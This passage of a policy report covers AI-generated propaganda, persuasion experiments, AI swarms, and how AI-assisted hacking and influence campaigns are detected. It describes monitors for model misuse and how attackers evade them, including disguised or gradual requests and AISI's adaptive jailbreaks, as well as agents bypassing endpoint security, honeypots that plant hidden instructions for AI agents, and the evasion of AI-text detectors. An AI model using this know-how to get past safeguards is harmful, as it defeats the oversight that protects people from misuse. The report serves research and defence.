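Wack and colleagues also tested whether the articles got worse as AI increased the operators' output. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch to AI and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

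An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic, and surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
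| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's best article on each topic, with better-written prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 points compared with reading nothing. But a propagandist without AI would write the articles by hand, and agreement was 4 points lower with GPT-3's articles than with human-written ones. The apparent gain for AI in the last row may be partly luck, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results themselves to pick the top article out of three. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay for a test.

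The claims were also fairly obscure, such as that Saudi Arabia had agreed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. People who have never heard of a claim know little that would contradict it, so the effects would probably be smaller on a familiar subject.

### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an AISI-led study published in *Science* in December 2025.

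Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 political positions, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so a 10-point effect does not mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides.

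Hackenburg and colleagues report that talking to a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved them by 6 to 7 points, about two-thirds as much as talking to the same model. Propagandists, who mostly publish posts and articles, could therefore get much of the effect without holding conversations. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

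The study also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

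The second row matters most for states. The system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. No developer could stop a state from doing the same on its own machines. However, the second model was trained on 56,283 conversations in which people had reported their opinions, and a covert operator would find such data hard to collect.

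Tailoring messages did little to make them more persuasive, even when the model knew a person's age, party and stated reasons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the MI6 chief's warning about "personalised manipulation", at least when a stranger argues about policy. They do not cover impersonating someone the target already knows, as in the case of the Iranian activist.

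### The cost in accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims, mostly with an AI fact-checker that they validated against professionals, and it rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But when they told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

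A system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the study.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. A state running a covert campaign would probably not mind the inaccuracy.

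In the same month, *Nature* published a study in which David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The American part had 2,306 participants. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). Chatbots had less effect on people who already supported the candidate. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

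The effect on Trump voters is smaller than the effects on policy views, perhaps because people have firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the study provides little evidence about covert influence.

### AI against expert persuaders

These studies mostly compare AI with no persuasion at all, but uplift depends on how well people would do the same job. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with five groups of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

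| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters came from the speed and length of its replies. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared.

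This limit applies to covert campaigns because a fake persona that instantly answers every comment with 300 words of statistics does not look like a person. If AI has to write like a person, it has no advantage over the best human persuaders. But a troll farm's staff are probably more like the online workers than champion debaters, and even the slowed-down AI was about twice as persuasive as those workers. AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once.

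Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### From a paid survey to a social media feed

A paid survey participant has agreed to discuss politics and has little else to do for nine minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for only two seconds before moving on. They may also see a reply that contradicts the post, which survey participants usually don't.

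Participants also usually know that they are talking to an AI, but this difference seems to matter less. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment on immigration policy that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result. Suspicion of political bias does seem to make a chatbot less persuasive, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). A foreign state may therefore gain more by hiding its own involvement than by hiding its use of AI.

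The best evidence on persuasion outside surveys comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 American voters. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

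The single open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point (95 per cent interval −1.6 to 3.7). A more sensitive three-question measure did detect a covert effect, but it was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's effect.

Basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even though people were paid to use the chatbot and added features steered them towards economic topics. Among those who did receive the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation, presumably because a passing mention is much weaker than a full argument.

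Participants were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. The experiment tested what a company could do with its own chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about fake accounts. But Velez and colleagues' participants already used the chatbot regularly, an advantage that a foreign operator starts without.

### How many minds does a post change?

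A rough calculation shows how a large effect in a survey can shrink to almost nothing in a real campaign. The number of people who still hold a changed opinion months later is

*M = V × a × e × k*

where *V* is the number of people who see a post, *a* the share who read it as attentively as a survey participant, *e* the share of those whom it persuades, and *k* the share of the effect that lasts.

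The values for *V* come from the most and least popular AI-written tweets from the Russian content farm linked to Rybar. I assume that each view is a different person and that 5 per cent of them read attentively. I also assume that the tweet persuades 20 per cent of these readers, about the same as GPT-3's full-length articles, and that 15 per cent of the effect lasts. All of these assumptions probably favour the propagandist.

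| Tweet | Views | Attentive readers | Persuaded at once | Still persuaded months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 57 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Least popular, but twice as persuasive | 57 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Most popular | 150,000 | 7,500 | 1,500 | 225 |

Doubling the persuasiveness of the unpopular tweet changes almost nothing, because hardly anyone sees it. The four factors count equally in the formula, but views can vary by a factor of thousands, and no experiment suggests that AI could improve persuasion by nearly that much. Posting more helps only if the extra posts reach additional people, and ten tweets to the same followers do not reach ten times as many people as one.

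The 225 people that the successful tweet was calculated to persuade could matter in a very close local election, but a national campaign would need many such successes. The calculation covers only persuasion, not threats against individual critics.

To measure how many people would talk to a chatbot, Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 to anyone who did. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. Their survey suggested that a conversation lastingly changes the minds of 5 in 100 people. At that rate, the advertisement would have changed about four people's minds.

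Researchers estimated from tests like this that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots work as well in real life as they do in a survey, and that videos work only 1 per cent as well in real life as they do in a survey. The experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14 per cent for videos, which would cut the cost of video advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter and make them much cheaper than chatbots.

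### Could swarms of AI personas change this?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) think the greater danger is swarms, large groups of AI agents that work together and imitate human social behavior. The agents could make a fringe opinion look like the common view, rather than win arguments one at a time. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks for Africa.

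The argument starts from the well-established finding that people judge a claim more likely to be true when they have heard it before. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, a practice that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls "CopyPasta". Identical messages are easy to recognise, but AI can word each one differently and give each persona its own history and style. Readers might then take more notice of a claim they would ignore from one stranger, because many people seem to have reached it independently.

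If this works, the calculation above understates what the propagandist could achieve, because it treats each post separately. The same person might see several personas in one discussion, and each might make the others more convincing.

Simulations in which AI agents play both the swarm and its audience can show whether the agents manage to coordinate, but they are weak evidence about persuasion because the audience's reactions also come from a model. Velez and colleagues offer some evidence from real people that repetition has limits. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more. However, participants heard the arguments from one chatbot, not from a crowd of apparently independent people, so the study does not test the central claim about consensus.

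Sceptics reply that the bottleneck is distribution. A model can invent a thousand personas in an afternoon, but they start without followers, and platforms can demand verification or remove them. If the personas mainly follow and like each other, no real person sees the supposed consensus. This happened to the Malaysian election platform's fake accounts, though that is only one case, and people still ran much of the operation.

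A swarm would have a better chance in places that already have an audience, such as local discussion groups or the comments under a popular post. If 500 people read a discussion with 60 participants and 20 of those are fake, the swarm makes up a third of the participants even if its accounts have no followers. To influence a national debate, though, it would have to do this in thousands of groups without moderators or regular members noticing. The Breakout Scale tends to underrate this kind of campaign, so the low ratings of known campaigns are weaker evidence against its effectiveness.

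In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. Felix Simon does not expect AI to have much influence on election results in the near future. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. Experiments that measure opinions on one policy or candidate would not detect that harm.

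## Can AI-assisted hacking be detected?

Defenders do catch AI-assisted hackers, but there is no published estimate of how many they miss. The company that provides the AI model can see the hacker's requests, unless the hacker runs an open-weight model. The organisation under attack can see what happens on its own network, but an AI agent's activity there can look much like an ordinary script's.

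### Monitoring requests

AI companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to pick out harmful requests. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used a fast classifier to scan every conversation for hacking or biology. A slower reasoning model then checked whatever the classifier flagged and blocked high-risk answers.

For two of the models, including Sol, OpenAI added probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. If a probe detected a pattern that tends to come before harmful content, the system paused the answer while a second check determined whether to block it. Probes need little extra computing because the model produces this activity anyway, whereas having a second, equally capable model read everything could double the computing required.

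OpenAI's whole system caught 80.6 per cent of the hacking cases in a deliberately difficult test. This result is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report how many harmless requests the system flagged, and a system that flagged everything would catch 100 per cent.

Google DeepMind has published figures for both kinds of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same prompts.

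| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for help with an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerge over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised within a story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The monitors are best at catching people who ask openly for help with an attack. They miss far more when the user hides the purpose or reveals it gradually, as a professional would. GTG-1002's operators similarly split their attacks into innocent-looking jobs. Letting the probe handle clear cases and sending the uncertain 8 per cent to Gemini reduced overall error, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

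Hacking agents also work for hours, so a monitor has to find the harmful parts of a very long record. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for this on about a million labelled segments of agents' work. The probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful segments. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which read the text and had its threshold set in the same way, caught 72.7 per cent. The probe wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless sessions in a difficult test set, and its false alarm rate on ordinary coding sessions was 0.56 per cent.

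These results probably overstate the probe's performance. An AI judge labeled the segments, and the test excluded those the judge could not clearly classify. Such borderline cases are common in security work, where the same request can come from an attacker or a defender.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past their company's model, Beam. Treating every attack the probe flagged as blocked reduced the attackers' success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. However, the attacking system had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to learn to evade detection. Even so, at least one attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

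Attackers who adapt can defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards, AISI's tests show. In every round, AISI found prompting methods that worked across many hacking tasks, often within hours. AISI had an advantage over real attackers because it could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' results. OpenAI worked to block the methods AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

### Investigating accounts

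The purpose of a harmless-looking request may be clearer alongside the user's other activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that users can combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. Linking accounts matters because users can divide work among them, as with the Korean-language accounts that OpenAI found in 2025, each of which concentrated on one kind of task.

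Accounts that pass a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then ban the user, restrict what the model will do, or monitor more of the user's activity as a whole. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can give each customer an identifier, so OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the rest.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic uses automated safeguards and human investigators, and has been developing ways to recognise an agent that carries out several stages of an attack or changes course on its own. The company also shares indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intrusion, with governments and other companies.

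Attackers are harder to detect when they use stolen access. Anthropic describes criminals, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who spent about three weeks using one victim's stolen access key to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

Neither company reports how many malicious accounts its investigations miss or how many innocent users they wrongly ban. OpenAI says that its safeguards for Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security, but does not say how often this happens.

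There is even less evidence on how well companies detect influence operations. The published error rates cover hacking and, in OpenAI's case, biology. A request to translate an article or write seven tweets is usually harmless, so the request alone gives a classifier little evidence of an operation. Investigators may need other evidence, such as posts on fake accounts that match the requested text, or the status reports that a Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit.

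A state can avoid all of this monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model will be some months behind the best closed ones.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. If 100 of a company's 10 million accounts are malicious, a detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent accounts will flag 99 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

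| Accounts | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only about 1 alert in 100 is correct. In general, the share of correct alerts is

*πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*

where *π* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Catching every malicious account would add only one correct alert. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent account in 100,000.

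Published tests are far too small to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested as a monitor flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with similar confidence would take around 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

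False alarms also build up. If a probe wrongly flags 0.56 per cent of sessions, and its errors are independent, an innocent person with 200 sessions has a 67 per cent chance of at least one flag. A company that banned people after a single flag would lose many of its regular customers.

A second check can raise the share of correct alerts to about half. If it still flags 99 per cent of the malicious accounts and clears 99 per cent of the innocent ones, about 98 malicious and 100 innocent accounts remain. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both may wrongly flag a professional penetration tester's requests. In that case, a different kind of evidence, such as proof of the customer's employer, would help more than having another model read the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that verify security professionals.

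### What defenders see on a network

The same arithmetic applies to organisations under attack, except that they have to check millions of recorded events a day instead of accounts. They mainly look for suspicious behaviour and for signatures, which match known malicious files or addresses. Attackers can now use AI to rebuild malware soon after a signature catches it.

Behavioural rules flag actions such as reading stored passwords or exporting a whole mailbox, which look much the same whether a person or an AI agent carries them out.

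Agents can also try to get past these defences. *BypassGym* (2026) tested five models against six security products that monitor individual computers. The agents had to run a malicious program without the product stopping it, and could use feedback from failed attempts to revise their work. Their success depended on both the model and the product, so a defence that stops one agent may not stop another.

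Recognising that an intruder is an AI agent is a separate problem. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about unauthorised agents on company computers, illustrates this with "behavioural twins". These are two programs that run the same commands and make connections in the same pattern, but contact different online services. If one is an AI agent and the other an ordinary script, a detector that looks only at behaviour must either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

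An AI agent might differ from a script in subtle ways, such as how its commands follow a model's replies. A company could also check whether programs on its own computers contact a known AI service, but this helps less against an outside attacker, whose model usually runs where the victim cannot see it.

### Do speed and timing reveal an AI agent?

Researchers have tested several possible signs of machine control, and most are easy to misread:

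- **Fast replies.** In tests for Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. But most ordinary bots were just as fast, so speed can help distinguish machines from people but not AI from scripts.
- **Pauses for thought.** An agent might act in bursts and then pause while its model decides what to do. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested this idea on agents that use web browsers. Removing all four measures designed to capture the pattern did not reduce detection. The useful clues were unnatural mouse movements and almost identical click lengths, which came from the software controlling the browser, not from the AI model.
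- **Working around the clock.** An agent does not need sleep, but three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) doubted that timing would be a reliable sign. Attackers learned long ago to randomise their timing, and an agent could work only during the day.

An agent can also add delays to its replies. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, by a co-author of the honeypot study, points out that this would slow an attack on thousands of servers. The delays would matter much less in an espionage operation against one ministry, where the intruders may plan to stay for months.

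The speed of AI attacks matters mainly for how quickly defenders must respond. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 attacks with four models, which typically first tried to exploit a flaw after about 30 seconds. That figure may not apply to other networks or faster models. But if real attacks are similarly fast, an analyst who reads the first alert a few minutes later will be too late to prevent the attempt. The study suggests watching for the shift from scanning to exploitation, which may be easier to recognise than any particular command.

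### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders leave open to attack so they can study whoever breaks in. Reworr and Volkov describe one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built to catch AI agents. Palisade set up servers that appeared to have weak security and gave some of them names that suggested government or defence work. It then hid messages to AI models in the login screen, files and output of common commands. One message asked for the name of the first US president as part of a secret command.

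A simple script would ignore the question, but an AI agent might answer it. A person could answer too, so the researchers also measured response time. One early visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, which suggested a human.

During the first three months or so, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed:

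| | Count |
|---|---|
| Interactions | 16,629,593 |
| Possible AI agents, which responded to a hidden message | 14 |
| Confirmed AI agents, which also replied quickly | 3 |

That is one possible agent per 1.2 million interactions. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

The honeypot shows that AI agents were already attacking servers on the open internet, but it is a poor guide to how many. It covered one kind of remote-login service and could identify only agents that fell for the trap. The researchers had not measured how often it missed agents or mistook people for them. State hackers have little reason to attack a random server. The counts end before 2026, so they do not cover the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November.

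Newer models may be harder to catch with honeypots. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to redirect it with hidden instructions, up from 96.23 per cent for Sol. Getting a model to give a revealing answer, which is all a honeypot requires, is easier than getting it to take a harmful action, but honeypots will probably still need regular updates.

Prompting can also help agents recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed what to look for, and 19 per cent of the time without the list.

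Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed traps that don't depend on tricking the model into following hidden instructions. One decoy service requires a written record of a software change before it releases what look like valuable passwords. The wording of the agent's record helps identify the model. Other traps test the scaffold, for instance by delaying a reply to see how long the agent waits.

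Using these traps, the researchers identified the right model from 15 candidates at least 90 per cent of the time, and the right scaffold from four candidates 92 per cent of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still provided useful clues. But choosing among known models is easier than recognising a state's privately modified model or telling an AI agent from a person.

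An alert from a decoy inside a company's network is much more likely to be genuine than an alert from another detector, because employees have little reason to use a fake server. A decoy on the open internet lacks this advantage because ordinary bots attack it constantly.

### Can AI help security analysts?

AI could also help defenders sort through their alerts. Several benchmarks test parts of this work. CyberSOCEval covers malware analysis and reasoning about reports on attackers, while ExCyTIn-Bench tests how well models answer questions by searching security logs.

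Newer tests are closer to an analyst's daily work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on 25 detailed investigations and 135 tasks that required separating real alerts from false ones. The benchmark supplies the relevant evidence, such as a section of recorded network traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH, in which a model must find the evidence itself before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it on.

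*SIR-Bench* (2026) addresses another weakness, which it calls "alert parroting". A model can sound convincing by repeating an alert's contents without investigating it. The benchmark has 794 cases based on 129 patterns of real incidents, and models get credit only for concrete evidence beyond the alert.

A model that did well on these tests could reduce the number of false alarms, much like the second check in the earlier calculation. But if it wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of real alerts, it would miss about 5 of the 99 malicious accounts that the detector had caught. Most of these tests also start with an alert or a question, so they cannot show whether AI would notice an intrusion that set off no alarm.

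### The British government's trial

AI can also help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which nine British government organisations used leading AI models to examine their published code. Staff met weekly for a month, and specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped them.

They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in AI usage fees, about £32 each, excluding staff time. The most serious could have let outsiders bypass logins, see private data or run their own commands. In one case, anyone could post a specially written comment on a software project and make its automated system run their code, which might have exposed passwords and let them alter the project. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

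The teams got the best results by giving models narrow tasks within a structured process. One team had a series of AI agents challenge each other's findings before a person checked every line. Another ran conventional scanners and then had models look for ways to combine the weaknesses into an attack. Even with this filtering, the agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them.

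The trial is good evidence that AI can find real weaknesses cheaply, but it does not measure uplift. The Centre did not report what the same teams would have found using only conventional scanners, and some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and under control. The trial also tested prevention, not detection. Fixing these weaknesses blocks some routes into a system, but it won't reveal an intruder who has already used one or who logs in with a stolen password.

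### Have researchers tested detection against realistic attackers?

Each available test covers only part of the contest between AI-assisted attackers and defenders. BypassGym uses real security products, but its agents only have to get one program running. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, so the attackers could not change tactics. AISI's hardest cyber range covers much more of an intrusion, but nobody was monitoring the network. Alias Robotics's tests had an automated defender but no ordinary users.

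None of these tests has skilled people using AI agents to break into a busy network while analysts try to find them among false alarms. An espionage group would also adapt over weeks, abandoning whatever set off an alert and keeping what worked. It is therefore unclear why AI agents have been identified in so few state intrusions. States may rarely use agents inside victims' networks, or defenders may be catching the intruders without realising AI was involved, or not catching them at all.

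## Can AI-assisted influence campaigns be detected?

Investigators catch some influence campaigns that use AI, often by showing that supposedly independent accounts or websites are acting together. Software that recognises AI-written text helps less, because social media posts are short and operators can easily make a model write more like a person. Software that looks for coordination does very well on campaigns that platforms have already removed, but worse on campaigns from a country it has not been trained on. No one knows how many campaigns go unnoticed.

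### Did AI write it, and are the accounts working together?

Showing that AI wrote a post rarely settles whether the post belongs to an influence campaign, because many honest people use AI to write or translate their posts. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase "as an AI language model", which chatbots often used when refusing a request. They checked 100 of the accounts that had posted it and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

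A covert campaign also doesn't need AI-written text. The International Burke Institute, the fake Russian think tank, copied most of its experts' articles from elsewhere, so a text detector would probably have classified them as human-written.

Platforms usually look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts or sites that act together while pretending to be independent. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) point out in *When Detection Fails* that every post in such a campaign may express a reasonable opinion. The campaign deceives readers about how many people independently hold that opinion. Coordination alone doesn't prove deception, since trade unions and fan clubs also get people to post the same thing at the same time. Investigators also have to show that the accounts are hiding their connection.

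### How detectors recognise AI text and images

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Statistical detectors use this by running a text through a model and measuring how predictable each word was. The simplest measure is the average log-likelihood:

*L = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)*

Here *n* is the number of words and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the ones before it. AI text tends to score higher than human text, so the detector flags any text that scores above a threshold. The method works best when the detector uses the same model that wrote the text, but defenders rarely know which model that was. Binoculars, a newer detector, compares the predictions of two open-weight models. Other detectors are classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples of human and AI text.

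Developers can also add a hidden signal, called a watermark, to text as the model generates it. In a common design, a secret key marks half of the possible words as "favoured" at each step, and the model chooses those words more often. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words in a text. If a watermarked model chose them 70 per cent of the time, a 300-word article would contain about 210 instead of the 150 expected by chance, a difference of nearly seven standard deviations. A 20-word post would contain about 14 instead of 10, but about 6 per cent of unwatermarked posts of that length would have at least 14 by chance. Paraphrasing also weakens a watermark, and someone running an open-weight model can remove it.

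Provenance labels are mainly for images and video. The camera or AI tool attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and the signature reveals any later tampering with the record. But a missing label is not evidence that a picture is real, because a screenshot does not keep the record and a state's own image generator need not create one.

Image classifiers trained on real and AI-generated pictures can help investigators spot fake profiles, but only if the profile photographs are AI-generated. The French advertising agency's fake news network, GTG-54002, used generated photographs for many of its commenting accounts. The fake accounts that Yang and Menczer found used selfies stolen from Instagram and other sites, so even a perfect classifier would label the photographs as real.

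### How well does text detection work on short posts?

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 AI-text detectors on posts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. The dataset has about 58,000 human posts and 414,000 versions of them written by seven AI models. The median post has nine words on Discord and 18 on Twitter.

They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI post a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best detector that had trained on similar posts reached 0.98, but the best off-the-shelf detector managed only 0.76, and three did worse than guessing. Detectors also lost accuracy on languages and platforms they had not trained on:

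| Trained on | Tested on | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| English Telegram posts | English Telegram posts | 0.96 |
| English Telegram posts | Arabic Telegram posts | 0.81 |
| English Telegram posts | Chinese Telegram posts | 0.73 |
| English, Spanish and Russian Telegram posts | Chinese Telegram posts | 0.86 |
| Discord posts | Discord posts | 0.98 |
| Discord posts | Twitter posts | 0.82 |
| Telegram posts | Twitter posts | 0.95 |

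*CEAID* (2025), a later benchmark for Central European languages, notes that MultiSocial has uneven numbers of posts per language and platform, which limits comparisons between languages. But MultiSocial's results show that detectors can work well on short posts if a platform trains them on its own posts and has examples of the kind of AI text it is looking for.

That condition is hard to meet. MultiSocial's AI posts are human posts that a model paraphrased three times, which Dawkins and colleagues consider an unlikely way to run a campaign. They instead generated tweets as an attacker might, producing 505,159 in English on 11 controversial subjects, including Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine. They used both ordinary models and models they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on up to 2,000 real tweets. Fine-tuning took ten minutes to three hours and cost 3 cents to $26.

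The fine-tuned models wrote much more like people. GPT-4o normally used far more emojis than human users and wrote longer tweets, but fine-tuning almost eliminated both differences. With the right training examples, a classifier identified tweets from the ordinary models with up to 99 per cent accuracy, but even under these ideal conditions it did significantly worse on tweets from the fine-tuned models. Off-the-shelf detectors had particular difficulty recognising the fine-tuned models' tweets. Training a detector on the output of closely related fine-tuned models did not solve the problem.

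People did no better, classifying tweets correctly only 54 per cent of the time in a study with 250 participants when the AI tweets came from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Dawkins and colleagues had tried only to make the tweets sound natural, not to evade detection. Some real operators do try to evade detection. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking operator who wrote for a radio station in the Central African Republic told Claude to remove formatting typical of AI.

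### Paraphrasing and unfamiliar models

An operator can also have a second program reword the text. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on such reworded text in eight languages, using news, academic writing, web pages and other texts that are mostly longer than social media posts. It reports F1 scores averaged over the human and AI classes. For the AI class, F1 combines the share of AI texts a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are right.

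The detector Binoculars scored 75.9 out of 100 on unaltered text. Paraphrasing cut its score to 53.5, and small changes to the characters cut it to 45.6. The simple log-likelihood method fell from 66.9 to 33.0 after paraphrasing, which is about what a detector would score by giving every text the same label. The best trained classifier averaged 95.6 across eight kinds of test, although altered characters also lowered trained classifiers' scores.

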